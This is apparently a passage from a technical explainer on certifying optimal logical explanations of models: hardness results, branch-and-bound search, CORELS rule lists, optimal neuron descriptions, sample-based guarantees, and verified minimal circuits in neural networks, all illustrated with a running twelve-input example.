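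They also considered whether any second-best explanation contains a particular hypothesis. Without a ranking by size, deciding this is Σ₂-complete, so showing that a hypothesis appears in none of them is a Π₂ problem. A question about a missing rule can take the same form. In the twelve-input example, A is missing from the best explanation but appears in the second-best, "A OR B", and the table of ten scores is enough to show both.

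### How much of the difference is certain

Most researchers believe that NP and coNP differ, but no one has proved it. As Liberatore and Schaerf point out, even the weaker claim that P differs from NP remains unproved. If NP and coNP were the same, any true claim that no better rule combination exists would have a short proof that is quick to check, as long as the claim is in coNP.

The hardness results also describe the worst case, and in a particular case the proof that no better combination exists can be very short. In the twelve-input example, rule C covers inputs 6 and 7, and no other rule covers either. Any formula built from the four rules must therefore cover both inputs or neither, whatever its length and connectives. If it covers both, it has a false positive and its IoU is at most 6/7. If it covers neither, it misses an input and its IoU is at most 5/6. So no such formula beats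 "B OR C", and the proof doesn't require scoring any of the infinitely many formulas.

Software can sometimes find such proofs in much larger problems. In an example from Barceló and colleagues, a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 recognises a handwritten 4 in an image of 784 black or white pixels. Changing 13 pixels makes it output 9, and this one altered image shows that 13 changes are enough. Showing by brute force that 12 are too few would mean trying about 10²⁶ images. Barceló and colleagues used solvers that avoid trying every case, and explained classifiers with hundreds of features and thousands of training examples in under two minutes, even for NP-hard problems.

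Artelt and colleagues stress that a hardness result does not make a type of explanation useless. They suggest looking for reasonable counterfactuals instead of optimal ones, and studying average cases as well as worst cases. But they also prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a counterfactual within even an exponentially large factor of the optimum for every neural network with yes-or-no inputs.

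The hardness results may not apply to short formulas, because they concern problems in which the size of the answer can grow with the size of the pool. A pool of 1,198 rules has about 10³⁶⁰ subsets, but if a formula can contain at most three concepts, the number of formulas grows only with the cube of the number of concepts, so an exhaustive search takes polynomial time. Scoring each formula is also quick when the reference is a fixed dataset, because no one has to consider inputs outside it. Showing that no better formula exists still takes more computation than showing that one does, because it means scoring 15 billion formulas instead of one.

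### No better combination of what?

"No better combination exists" is always relative to a candidate pool, a length limit, a metric and a dataset. Changing any one of these in the twelve-input example can change the best explanation:

| Change | Best explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | B OR C | 0.857 |
| Only one rule allowed | A | 0.667 |
| New rule E, covering inputs 4, 5 and 6 | B OR E | 1 |
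| F-beta with β = 0.5 instead of IoU | A OR B | 0.962 |
| Input 6 missing from the data | A OR B | 1 |

A proof that a formula is the best also covers only formulas of the permitted form. La Rosa and Gilpin assume that each concept joins the end of the formula, which excludes descriptions such as "(water AND blue) OR (grass AND green)". An excluded formula could still be better than the one proven best.

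The dataset is the easiest of these conditions to forget, because the data are often a sample from a much larger population. Suppose someone tests the ten explanations on six of the twelve inputs, chosen at random. Half of such samples leave out input 6, the only one on which "A OR B" is wrong. On those samples, an exhaustive search would correctly find that nothing beats "A OR B", although "B OR C" is better on the full set.

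Cooper and Amgoud show how the same problem affects sufficient reasons. Their model has four yes-or-no features and outputs yes if both of the first two or both of the last two are present. In a sample of six inputs, every input with the first feature gets a yes, so that feature alone appears to be a sufficient reason. But the sample contains no input that has the first feature and lacks the second. Over all 16 possible inputs, eight have the first feature, and the model outputs yes on only five of them.

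Working from a sample makes the problem much easier. With n features and m inputs in the sample, an algorithm can test one of Cooper and Amgoud's widest-coverage explanations in time proportional to m²n, and the model can be a black box. However, the resulting explanations may contradict each other. From a sample of animals, someone might conclude that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, but if the sample doesn't include one, nothing in it refutes either explanation.

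A large random sample can still support a weaker claim about the population. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a share measured on a random sample is likely to be from the true share. About 18,000 independent inputs are enough to estimate one formula's error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Doing this for all 15 billion formulas at once takes about 136,000. If no formula beats the chosen one on a sample of that size, we can be 95% confident that none has a true error rate more than two percentage points lower. This is only about seven times as much data, but each input must be scored with all 15 billion formulas. The inputs must also be independent, and a million pixels from a few images would not be.

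## How can a search prove that it has missed no better combination?

A search doesn't have to score every combination if it can show that whole groups of them can't have the highest IoU. In the twelve-input example, a greedy search takes the best single rule, A, and adds whichever rule raises the IoU most. It stops at "A OR B", with an IoU of 5/6 (0.833), because it never tries a pair without A. A beam search that keeps the two best single rules, A and B, would find "B OR C" at 6/7 (0.857), but it would not prove that no other combination scores higher.

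Rule C wrongly covers input 7, rule D wrongly covers input 8, and adding more rules with OR cannot remove an input. Any explanation that contains C or D therefore has at least one false positive, so its IoU is at most 6/7 even if it covers all six inputs on which the model outputs yes.

| Explanations | Number | Why none beats 6/7 |
|---|---|---|
| any with C or D | 7 | at least one false positive, so at most 6/7 |
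| A | 1 | 4/6 |
| B | 1 | 3/6 |
| A OR B | 1 | 5/6 |

This table is a certificate that "B OR C" is optimal. To check it, someone has to confirm that each row is correct and that the rows cover all ten explanations. The table doesn't prove that "B OR C" is the only explanation with an IoU of 6/7, because the first row allows ties.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound turns this kind of argument into a procedure. The search divides the combinations into branches, such as all those that begin with A. For each branch, it calculates a bound, which is a score that no combination in the branch can exceed. If the bound is no higher than the best score found so far, the search prunes the branch, meaning it discards the whole branch without scoring anything in it.

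In the example, a simple bound for a partial explanation is 6 / (6 + FP), where FP is the number of false positives it already has. The bound is 1 for A, B and "A OR B", and at most 6/7 for every other partial explanation.

The order of the search affects how much it can prune. If it starts with A, its best score is 0.833 when it reaches "A OR C". The bound there is 0.857, so the search has to score that pair. It has to score "A OR D" for the same reason, which brings the total to six explanations. If it starts with B and tries "B OR C" first, it already has a score of 0.857 and only needs to score A and "A OR B" as well. A good early guess doesn't prove that no combination is better, but it shortens the proof, so it often makes sense to run a fast approximate search first.

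### Removing rules from the pool

A search can also save work by removing rules from the candidate pool before it starts. This is sound if the remaining rules are certain to include at least one of the best combinations.

The search can safely discard rule D. The only input D covers correctly is 1, which B also covers, and B has no false positives. Replacing D with B in an explanation therefore never lowers the IoU, and if the explanation already contains B, removing D doesn't lower it either. Without D, six explanations remain instead of ten.

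Removing C because its IoU of 0.429 is lower than A's or B's would be a mistake, since C belongs to the best pair. A rule's own score doesn't show whether it is useful in combination, whereas the argument against D covers every combination D could appear in. That argument depends on which connectives explanations can use. If they could use AND NOT, a rule that covers many wrong inputs might be useful for excluding them.

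### CORELS and the cost of a rule

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018) applies branch and bound to rule lists with an algorithm called CORELS, which the team first presented in 2017. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules. The first rule that covers an input determines the output, and a default applies if none does. One list that CORELS found predicts that a defendant will reoffend within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no reoffending.

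CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

objective = share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

The user chooses the penalty λ (lambda). If λ is 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it corrects the output for more than 1% of the examples.

The main lower bound for a partial list is the error from its rules plus the penalty for those rules. Later rules can't correct these errors, because the first rule that covers an input decides its output. So every longer list that starts with the same rules has an objective at least as high as this bound. If the bound equals or exceeds the best objective found so far, CORELS discards all of those longer lists.

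Another bound comes from inputs that no list can tell apart. If exactly the same rules in the pool cover two inputs, every list gives both the same output. If their correct outputs differ, every list gets at least one of them wrong. Inputs 6 and 7 in the running example are such a pair, so every rule list makes at least one error on the twelve inputs.

With λ set to 0.05, this is enough to find the best objective. Each rule in the lists named below predicts yes, and the default prediction is no.

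| Rule list | Errors | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| no rules | 6/12 | 0.500 |
| A, the best single rule | 2/12 | 0.217 |
| A, then B | 1/12 | 0.183 |
| B, then C | 1/12 | 0.183 |
| any list with three or more rules | at least 1/12 | at least 0.233 |

No list with two rules can do better than 0.183, and longer lists are worse even if they make the fewest possible errors. The two lists tie because, unlike IoU, the objective counts both kinds of error equally.

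A rule that captures too little data cannot be in an optimal list. Suppose a rule captures only a share s of the examples after earlier rules have captured theirs. Deleting it would at worst make the list wrong on all of those examples, which would raise the error by s, but it would also remove the rule's penalty of λ. If s is less than λ, the shorter list must be better. With λ at 0.1, B cannot follow A, because A captures inputs 2 and 3 and leaves B only input 1. Dropping B adds 0.083 to the error but removes a penalty of 0.1. A alone is then the best list, with an objective of 0.267.

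Angelino and colleagues also prove a stricter version, in which each rule must classify at least a share λ of the examples correctly. The weaker version is still useful because it applies before the search begins, so rules that cover less than a share λ of the data can be left out of the pool without losing the best list.

They also save work by considering different orders of the same rules together. Two partial lists with the same rules in a different order capture the same examples, so only the one whose bound is lower needs extending. For lists of up to five rules from a pool of 100, this cuts the maximum number of partial lists from about 9.1 billion to 390 million. For ten rules from a pool of 1,000, the maximum falls from about 10³⁰ to 2.7 × 10²⁴, which is still far too many to examine, but in practice the other bounds rule out enough of them to make the search feasible.

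On datasets with hundreds of rules and thousands of examples, CORELS usually found an optimal list within seconds but took up to about ten minutes to prove that no better one existed. Its lists predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a secret commercial model, which supports Angelino and colleagues' argument that such predictions may not need one.

The certificate is a completed search, in which every possible list has been either scored or eliminated by a bound. It applies to one pool of rules, one value of λ and the training data, so another list could still do better on new cases. Anyone can also judge a faster method by comparing its list with the known optimum.

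Later exhaustive searches find more than a single best answer. For example, a 2022 method lists the whole Rashomon set of small decision trees. Every rule list can be written as a decision tree and vice versa, so the two search problems are closely related.

### Proving the best description of a neuron

La Rosa and Gilpin applied similar ideas to logical descriptions of units, where the search is much larger. Their method calculates upper and lower estimates of a formula's IoU from a few counts, without comparing the formula with the unit pixel by pixel.

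They first separate the pixels that carry exactly one concept label from those that carry several. We can call these unshared and shared pixels. A formula's hits are the pixels it covers where the unit is active, and its extras are the pixels it covers where the unit is inactive. IoU can then be written as

IoU = (unshared hits + shared hits) / (active pixels + unshared extras + shared extras)

Two concepts can never overlap on unshared pixels, so the counts there can be combined exactly. OR adds them, AND leaves none, and AND NOT keeps the count of the formula on its left. Only the counts on shared pixels are uncertain. If two concepts have 30 and 20 hits on shared pixels, joining them with OR gives at least 30, when one set contains the other, and at most 50, when they don't overlap. The total also can't exceed the number of active shared pixels. If a table prepared in advance shows that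 the two concepts never overlap, the total is exactly 50.

The same calculation works on the twelve-input example, with inputs in place of pixels and rules in place of concepts. The model outputs yes on six inputs. Five of them are shared, and only C covers the other, input 6.

| Pair | Do they overlap? | Lower estimate | Upper estimate | True IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | yes | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
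| A OR C | yes | 0.714 | 0.857 | 0.714 |
| A OR D | no | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| B OR C | no | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| B OR D | yes | 0.429 | 0.571 | 0.429 |
| C OR D | no | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

For "A OR B", the rules have four and three shared hits, which add up to seven. Only five such inputs exist, so the upper estimate is 5/6 and the lower estimate is 4/6. The lower estimate for "B OR C" is 0.857, and no pair has a higher upper estimate, so the counts alone prove that no pair is better than "B OR C".

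If a formula can still grow, the method must allow for concepts not yet added. If two places remain and both connectives are OR, it adds the two largest hit counts in the pool, caps the total at the number of active pixels, and assumes that the new concepts bring no extras. If AND is possible, it assumes that all the extras disappear. Because these assumptions are very optimistic, the bound is loose but never too low.

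The search itself is best-first, meaning that it always examines the candidate with the highest upper estimate next:

1. It counts the hits and extras of every concept and estimates what each could grow into.
2. It takes the candidate with the highest upper estimate and recalculates that estimate more precisely.
3. If the candidate is still promising and can grow, the search adds every possible concept with every connective and estimates the results.
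4. If the candidate is complete, the search calculates its exact IoU.
5. Whenever the highest lower estimate rises, the search removes every candidate whose upper estimate is below it.

The search ends when no candidates are left. It can't have removed the best formula along the way, because that formula's upper estimate is at least its true IoU, which is at least as high as any lower estimate.

The more precise calculation in step 2 applies the limits to each image separately. Suppose a unit is active on ten shared pixels in each of two images, and two concepts each cover eight of them in the first image and none in the second. Using totals, the concepts could have up to 16 hits together, since 16 is less than the 20 active pixels. Using each image separately, they can have at most ten, since only ten pixels are active in the first image. The per-image calculation is slower, so the search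 uses totals to decide which candidates to keep and calculates per-image limits only for the candidates it examines.

### How long the proof takes

La Rosa and Gilpin tested the method on 50 random units from ResNet18, an image classifier trained to recognise scenes, with formulas of up to three concepts. They used three sets of labelled images. The 25 concepts in Cityscapes and the 847 in an extended version of ADE20K never overlap, while the 1,198 in Broden often do. The table gives the average time per unit.

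| Search | Cityscapes | ADE20K | Broden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal search | 0.08 seconds | 91 seconds | 96 minutes |
| Ordinary beam search | 2.8 seconds | 7.5 minutes | 99 minutes |
| Beam search with the new estimates | 0.17 seconds | 12 seconds | 2 minutes |

The optimal search takes about as long as an ordinary beam search on Broden and is much faster on the other two datasets. On those two, it calculated an exact IoU for only one formula per unit, probably because the estimates are exact when concepts never overlap. On Broden, it still calculated only 47 exact IoUs on average, but it needed about 128 million estimates. A layer of 500 units would take about a month on the single graphics card used in the experiments.

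They also compare their method with brute force, which they say would take about 400 million hours in the two larger settings. This figure seems too high for the formulas they tested. At their assumed 0.005 seconds per formula, 400 million hours is enough time to score about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ formulas, but their own equation for counting formulas gives only 1.5 × 10¹⁰ for Broden with up to three concepts. Scoring those would take about 21,000 hours, and even allowing four concepts would take only about 77 million hours. Brute force is impractical either way, but with up to three concepts their method saves far less time than their comparison suggests.

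### What beam search had missed

Because La Rosa and Gilpin knew the optimum, they could check how often beam search had found it. They ran the comparison on three image classifiers, using the Broden dataset and a beam of five. The last two columns give the average IoU for units where the two searches returned different formulas.

| Model | Beam result differs | Share of these with the same IoU | Beam IoU | Optimal IoU |
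|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9% | 17% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 2% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet161 | 39% | 27% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The paper calls all of these beam results non-optimal, including those that tie with the optimum. Excluding the ties, beam search scored below the optimum on about 7% of units for ResNet18, 23% for AlexNet and 28% for DenseNet161.

Beam search lost only around 5% or 6% of the IoU score on average, but its descriptions could differ considerably from the optimal ones. For one ResNet18 unit, it returned "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", with an IoU of 0.0435, while the optimal formula was "pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool", at 0.0466. A reader of the first formula would think the unit was related to bedrooms. For both formulas, the overlap with the unit's active regions is less than 5% of the combined area, so neither fully describes the unit.

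Most of the differences involved new concepts, often joined by AND or AND NOT. For another unit, the best formula was "(table OR chair) AND dining room", at 0.051, while beam search found "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", at 0.045. "Table OR chair" probably covers too many images to rank among the five best pairs, so beam search drops it before "dining room" can be added to narrow it down.

In other cases, the two searches used the same concepts but joined them differently. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". Beam search's description suggests that the unit would not respond to a ball pit in a dining room, but this is untested because no image in the dataset shows one. Some images do show flowers in dining rooms, and the data support excluding those.

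La Rosa and Gilpin treat this as a failure of beam search, and the second formula is less misleading. But the two formulas cover exactly the same pixels, so they have the same IoU, and a proof of optimality gives no reason to prefer either. Choosing between them requires another criterion, such as excluding a concept only when it overlaps with what it is supposed to narrow.

The search is much slower for units with no clear meaning, which the paper defines as those with an IoU below 0.04, because many formulas have similar, very low scores and the search can prune few of them. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running beam search first and looking for the optimum only when a unit seems interpretable. The DenseNet161 units on which the searches differed had an average optimal IoU of 0.041, barely above the cut-off, so many of the missed optima probably belong to units for which the optimum matters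 little.

The search is also slow on datasets where nearly every item has several labels, as in some language data, because few counts are exact. Longer formulas slow it too, because the optimistic assumptions about future concepts let it rule out few candidates.

### When a search stops early

A branch-and-bound search that runs out of time can still give a guarantee. At any moment, it has a best score so far and a bound for each branch it has not ruled out. The difference between that score and the highest remaining bound is the optimality gap.

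Suppose the search in the twelve-input example stops after scoring every explanation that contains A. Its best result is "A OR B", which scores 0.833. The branch that begins with B still has a bound of 1, so the gap is 0.167, and no explanation can beat "A OR B" by more than that. The best explanation, "B OR C", beats it by only 0.024. If the search goes on to score "B OR C", its best score rises to 0.857. No remaining branch has a higher bound, so the gap is then zero.

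The gap measures what remains unproven, so it can be large even when the answer is good. A search that tried "B OR C" first would have the best explanation immediately, but its gap would be 0.143 until it had dealt with A and B. CORELS minimizes its objective, so its gap is the best objective found minus the lowest bound among the partial lists still to be searched. Ordinary beam search has no gap, because it discards combinations without a bound on how well their extensions could have scored.

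### Guarantees from samples

All these proofs require a fixed set of inputs on which the reference is known. If a black-box model has too many possible inputs to check, a search can find the best rule on a sample and then bound the likely error from using only a sample.

Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, did this for rules that explain one prediction. Their rule may use at most k features of the input, such as "stable income" and "low debt" for a loan applicant. They draw random inputs, run the model on each, and find the allowed rule with the fewest errors on the sample. They use a solver for the last step, which is NP-hard even with these restrictions.

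This kind of guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability the rule's true error is close to the lowest possible. For example, with 30 features and at most three in a rule, there are 4,526 possible rules for a given input. With about 2,400 random inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the best rule on the sample is at most ten percentage points worse than the best rule overall. If the solver stops early, its optimality gap must be added to the ten points.

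This calculation treats the rule as a complete description of the model. The error therefore includes inputs that the rule doesn't cover but to which the model gives the same output, as well as inputs for which the rule gives the wrong output. Rule A, for example, has perfect precision but an error of 2/12, because it misses inputs 1 and 6. Koriche and colleagues connect error and precision by proving that, on average over the inputs to be explained, the chance that the rule gives the wrong output is no higher than this error.

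A rule can have a low average error and still be useless to the person whose prediction it is meant to explain. Suppose a rule covers two inputs out of 1,000, is right about one of them, and misses nothing. Its error is 0.1%, but its precision is 50%. The guarantee can also be very weak when many separate conditions lead a model to the same output, because any short rule must then miss many inputs. Still, Koriche and colleagues report that their rules were more precise than those from Anchors on various datasets, with reasonable solving times.

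### Trusting the program or checking the proof

A proof that an algorithm always finds the optimum doesn't prove that a particular program found it, because the program could contain a mistake. A single faulty bound can make the search discard the best combination, finish normally, and report that nothing better exists.

La Rosa and Gilpin's paper shows how easily this could happen, because it gives two different formulas for the largest number of extras a description can have after AND NOT. The correct one adds all the unshared extras. The one in the main text caps them at the number of shared pixels where the unit is inactive, so for an image with ten unshared extras and no shared pixels, it gives zero instead of ten. This makes the lower estimate too high, which could cause the search to remove the best description. The error may be only a misprint, and the program may use the correct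 formula, but readers cannot tell from the optimality proof.

Checking the result with a separate program is safer. Some solvers for logical problems record every step of their reasoning in a file called a proof log, and a much simpler program checks each step. The user has to trust the checker but not the solver. The certificate from CORELS, by contrast, can be trusted only if the search program applied every bound correctly.

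For rule combinations, a log would resemble the four-row table for the twelve-input example, listing each discarded branch with its bound and each scored combination with its score. The checker would recalculate the bounds and scores from the data and confirm that the discarded branches and scored combinations together include every candidate. This last check is essential because a log could be correct in every line and still omit the branch that contained the best combination.

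Such a log might have to account for more than 100 million estimates for a typical ResNet18 unit on Broden. But each estimate takes only a few sums to check, and a single line can rule out a partial formula and every longer formula built from it.

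## Can the same proofs be given for circuits and rules read out of neural networks?

So far, researchers have proved such results only for very small networks or for narrow questions about large ones. They could prove that they had found the best description of a neuron because the images and the list of concepts were fixed. Such proofs are harder for rules and circuits from inside a language model, because the model accepts an enormous range of texts and its parts affect one another.

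### Rules from attention heads

The rules that Friedman and colleagues extracted from GPT-2 small describe attention heads. At each position in a text, a head collects information from that position and earlier ones. It gives each of them a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Friedman and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split the head's input and output into features, then calculated two scores:

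- The attention score measures how strongly a feature at the current position draws the head's attention to a feature at an earlier one.
- The value score measures how much the earlier feature raises or lowers an output feature once the head attends to it.

If both scores are positive, they give a skip-gram rule, under which an output feature is active when one token (a word or part of a word) follows another, with any text in between. For example, one first-layer feature is active at "then" if "If" came earlier.

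An absence rule describes a token that suppresses a feature. For example, another first-layer feature is active at the "com" of a web address, after "://", unless the text contains "twitter".

| Earlier token | Attention score with "com" | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| twitter | 0.097 | −0.007 |

The value score of "twitter" is close to zero, so it adds little to the output feature directly and mainly draws attention away from "://". Leaving aside how active each feature is, the output feature would receive 0.119 if the head attended only to "://", and 0.056 if it split its attention equally between the two tokens. Friedman and colleagues also found a few counting rules, such as a feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

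There are about 600 million possible pairs of input features, so they used a shortcut to narrow them down. For each output feature, they kept the 100 earlier features with the highest value scores and, for each of those, the 100 current features with the highest attention scores. This left 10,000 pairs per output feature. They ranked these either by the product of the two scores or by a gradient, which measures how much each pair affects the output feature on a small set of texts. The explanation joins the top pairs with OR.

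They then tested how well the rules predicted whether a feature was active, using 100 features from each head. Recall rose as they added pairs. The gradient ranking reached a higher recall with fewer pairs than the other ranking, but its precision was lower. Features in later layers needed more pairs and had lower F1 scores. Precision may be overstated because a rule list that never predicts "active" gets a precision of 1 by convention, and because the inactive examples were random texts, which seldom resemble the texts that activate a feature.

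A list of skip-gram rules would wrongly predict that the web-address feature is active at "http://twitter.com". Adding more rules with OR can't correct this, because the explanation needs "AND NOT twitter". The candidate pool is also unlikely to contain the missing token, because it keeps the features with the highest value scores, and a suppressing feature has a negative score.

Friedman and colleagues therefore searched for suppressing features separately. The paper variously reports that over a quarter, over a third, and a majority of output features have one. Of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule, between 5% and 25% also contained a suppressing feature. When they added a suppressing token to the start of a text up to four times, the average activation fell further with each copy. One such text is enough to show that a token can suppress a feature. But they checked only the best pair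 for each feature, so features with no suppressor found may still have one.

The descriptions also leave out large parts of the network, including the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, and they don't explain how several heads work together. Each rule covers one pair of features, although attention depends on all the features at both positions. For instance, "if" might lose its effect when it is far from "then". The method also assumes that the feature that attracts attention is the one that affects the output, but in some heads a word's position may attract the attention while its meaning determines the effect.

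### Circuits that overlap and circuits that work

Circuit discovery looks for the parts of a network that a task requires. A typical method removes one part at a time by replacing its output with zero or an average value, which researchers call patching. It puts the part back if the network's behaviour changes too much.

Two methods can find very different circuits that work equally well, because a network may have several ways to compute the same thing. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network has six parts and outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1, an operation called XOR.

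| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | 0 |

The whole network always outputs x₂, as do a circuit with only v₁ and a circuit with only v₂ and v₄. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but they share no parts, so their IoU is 0. A circuit with v₁ to v₅ also outputs x₂, but removing v₁ leaves a circuit that always outputs 0. These two circuits have an IoU of 0.8, although only the first is faithful.

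Real networks show both patterns. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 small on completing a date range with a later year. One circuit used 4% of the model's connections and another used 1%, and both were right every time. Their IoU is at most 0.25, which it reaches if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. On the Mary-and-John task, two circuits also with perfect accuracy used 30% and 12.9% of the connections, so their IoU is at most 0.43.

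Experiments by Hadad and colleagues show the opposite pattern. For each of 100 small groups of handwritten digits, they found two circuits in the same network. The first had to match the network only on the images themselves, while the second had to match it on every image whose pixels each differed from the original's by no more than a set amount. They then tested whether the first circuit also met the stricter requirement.

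| Largest pixel change | Neurons only in the first circuit | Neurons only in the second | IoU | First circuits that met the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.70 | 2.64 | 0.78 | 46% |
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 4.10 | 0.71 | 19% |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 16.11 | 0.43 | 0% |

The IoU figures here come from the average counts, though the paper's text gives about 0.9 for the first row. With the smallest pixel changes, the two circuits shared most of their neurons, but more than half of the first circuits failed. IoU counts every neuron equally, so it can't show that a circuit lacks an essential one.

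### Proving that a circuit matches the network

No one can test every altered image, because there are infinitely many. Hadad and colleagues instead join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. A single image with a larger difference shows that the circuit fails. The verifier uses branch and bound to rule out such an image.

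The second property they certify concerns patching. A circuit might work when the removed parts are set to zero but fail when they have other realistic values, so the verifier checks every combination of values that those parts could take on nearby images.

The table compares circuits that only had to match on the original images with circuits certified for altered images. The circuits are made of neurons in the first row and image filters in the others.

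| Network's task | Parts in network | Parts in ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that met the requirement | Parts in certified circuit | Time to find certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

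Finding an ordinary circuit took less than a second. Certifying the patching property took up to 90 minutes, for the photograph network, and the resulting circuits kept about 66 of its 72 filters, so they explain little about which parts matter. One table in the paper lists 31 neurons for the digit network, but the network's layers add up to 34.

The guarantee is also weaker than an exact match. For digits, the circuit's raw score for the correct digit could differ from the network's by up to 2. A difference of 2 would change the odds of the correct digit by a factor of about seven if the other scores stayed the same. The test also didn't cover the scores for the other nine digits. When Hadad and colleagues required all ten scores to stay within 4 of the network's, the certified circuits kept an average of 28 neurons.

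### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Researchers often call a circuit minimal, but the word can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality, from weakest to strongest, and their XOR network has an example of each.

| Kind | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
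| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The third example is twice the size of the smallest circuit, yet it passes every test that involves only removing parts, as does an irreducible reason that is not the smallest.

Stronger kinds of minimal circuits take more checks to find. In a network with 34 parts, a binary search needs about six checks to find a quasi-minimal circuit. Trying to remove each part once takes 34 checks. Repeating this until no single part can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but can take up to 595 checks.

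One pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a faithful circuit never breaks it. The XOR network doesn't have this property, because v₁ is faithful alone but not together with v₂. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds if a circuit must meet both of their requirements and two further conditions hold. First, the range of images used for patching must include the range used for inputs. Second, if some parts have their values from one image and the rest have their values from another, a single image in the range must produce that same combination. The second condition is hard to meet. If two neurons always have equal values, for example, no image can give them different ones.

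### A lower bound from blocking sets

If adding parts never breaks a circuit, we can prove how small a faithful circuit can be. A blocking set is a group of parts whose removal makes the whole network fail the test. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from every blocking set. Otherwise, we could add all the other parts outside the blocking set to the circuit and get a network that fails, which contradicts the assumption.

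A minimum hitting set is the smallest selection that includes at least one member of each blocking set. A faithful circuit must also include a member of each blocking set, so it cannot be smaller. This bound holds even if the search has found only some of the blocking sets.

The same argument works for the twelve-input example. Suppose the test is whether an explanation covers all six inputs on which the model outputs yes. Adding a rule with OR never uncovers an input, so the assumption holds. Removing all the rules in any one row below would leave an input uncovered, so the rules in each row form a blocking set.

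| Inputs | Rules that cover them |
|---|---|
| 6 | C |
| 1 | B, D |
| 2 and 3 | A, B |
| 4 and 5 | A, C |

The first two rows have no rule in common, so any explanation that passes needs at least two rules. "B OR C" includes a rule from every row, so no smaller explanation passes. No other pair works, because C is essential and only B appears in both the second and third rows.

The algorithm of Hadad and colleagues finds blocking sets of one part, then of two, and so on. After each step, it finds a minimum hitting set and tests it as a circuit. A set that passes is provably the smallest circuit. In the example, the first step finds only the set containing C, and C alone fails. The second step skips every pair that includes C, because removing C is already known to cause failure. It finds the sets "B, D" and "A, B", and the new minimum hitting set, "B OR C", passes.

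They ran this on the digit network for 50 single images, with blocking sets of up to three neurons. There are 6,579 groups of that size or smaller, so each image required thousands of checks, which they divided among 14 parallel processes. None of the circuits they found was smaller than the bound. In "some runs", the circuit from a single removal pass matched the bound, and some hitting sets passed the test themselves. The paper plots these results but gives no count. They excluded one run because the test was so easy that a circuit with no parts passed.

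### Certifying stability instead of size

Anani and colleagues instead certify that small changes to the example data would not change which parts a discovery method selects. They run the method 1,000 times, and in each run every example has the same chance of being deleted, which is 60% in their main image experiments. They certify a part as in the circuit if it appears in more than 95% of the resulting circuits, and as out if it is missing from more than 95%. Any other part is undecided and is left out of the final circuit.

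The guarantee follows from a simple calculation. Suppose someone replaces one example. In 60% of the runs, the method deletes that example anyway, so the replacement makes no difference. It can therefore change the result in at most 40% of runs. A part that appeared in more than 95% of circuits would still appear in more than 55%, which is a majority. For r changes, a deletion probability p and a threshold τ, a part keeps its majority if

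p^r ≥ 1.5 − τ

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this allows one change but not two. Allowing 59 changes at the same threshold would require deleting about 99% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with large datasets. The method estimates the percentages from a limited number of runs, so the results hold with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

This certificate doesn't show that the circuit is minimal or faithful. A discovery method that ignored the data and always returned the same arbitrary parts would get a perfect certificate. "Certified out" means only that the method consistently omits a part, and the network may still need it. In the date task, the circuit with 1% of the connections shows that the one with 4% was not the smallest, but an even smaller circuit could exist.

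Anani and colleagues therefore test accuracy separately. In an image classifier, their circuits for individual classes had an average accuracy of 95%, compared with 78% for the whole model. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the circuits averaged 94% and the model 7%. However, they tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles, so this measure has the same weakness as recall. A circuit that is right where the model is wrong also doesn't describe the model faithfully.

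The undecided parts can still be informative. For the class "digital watch", the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while the undecided ones responded mostly to things that often appear with watches, such as hands and wrists.

### The distance to current models

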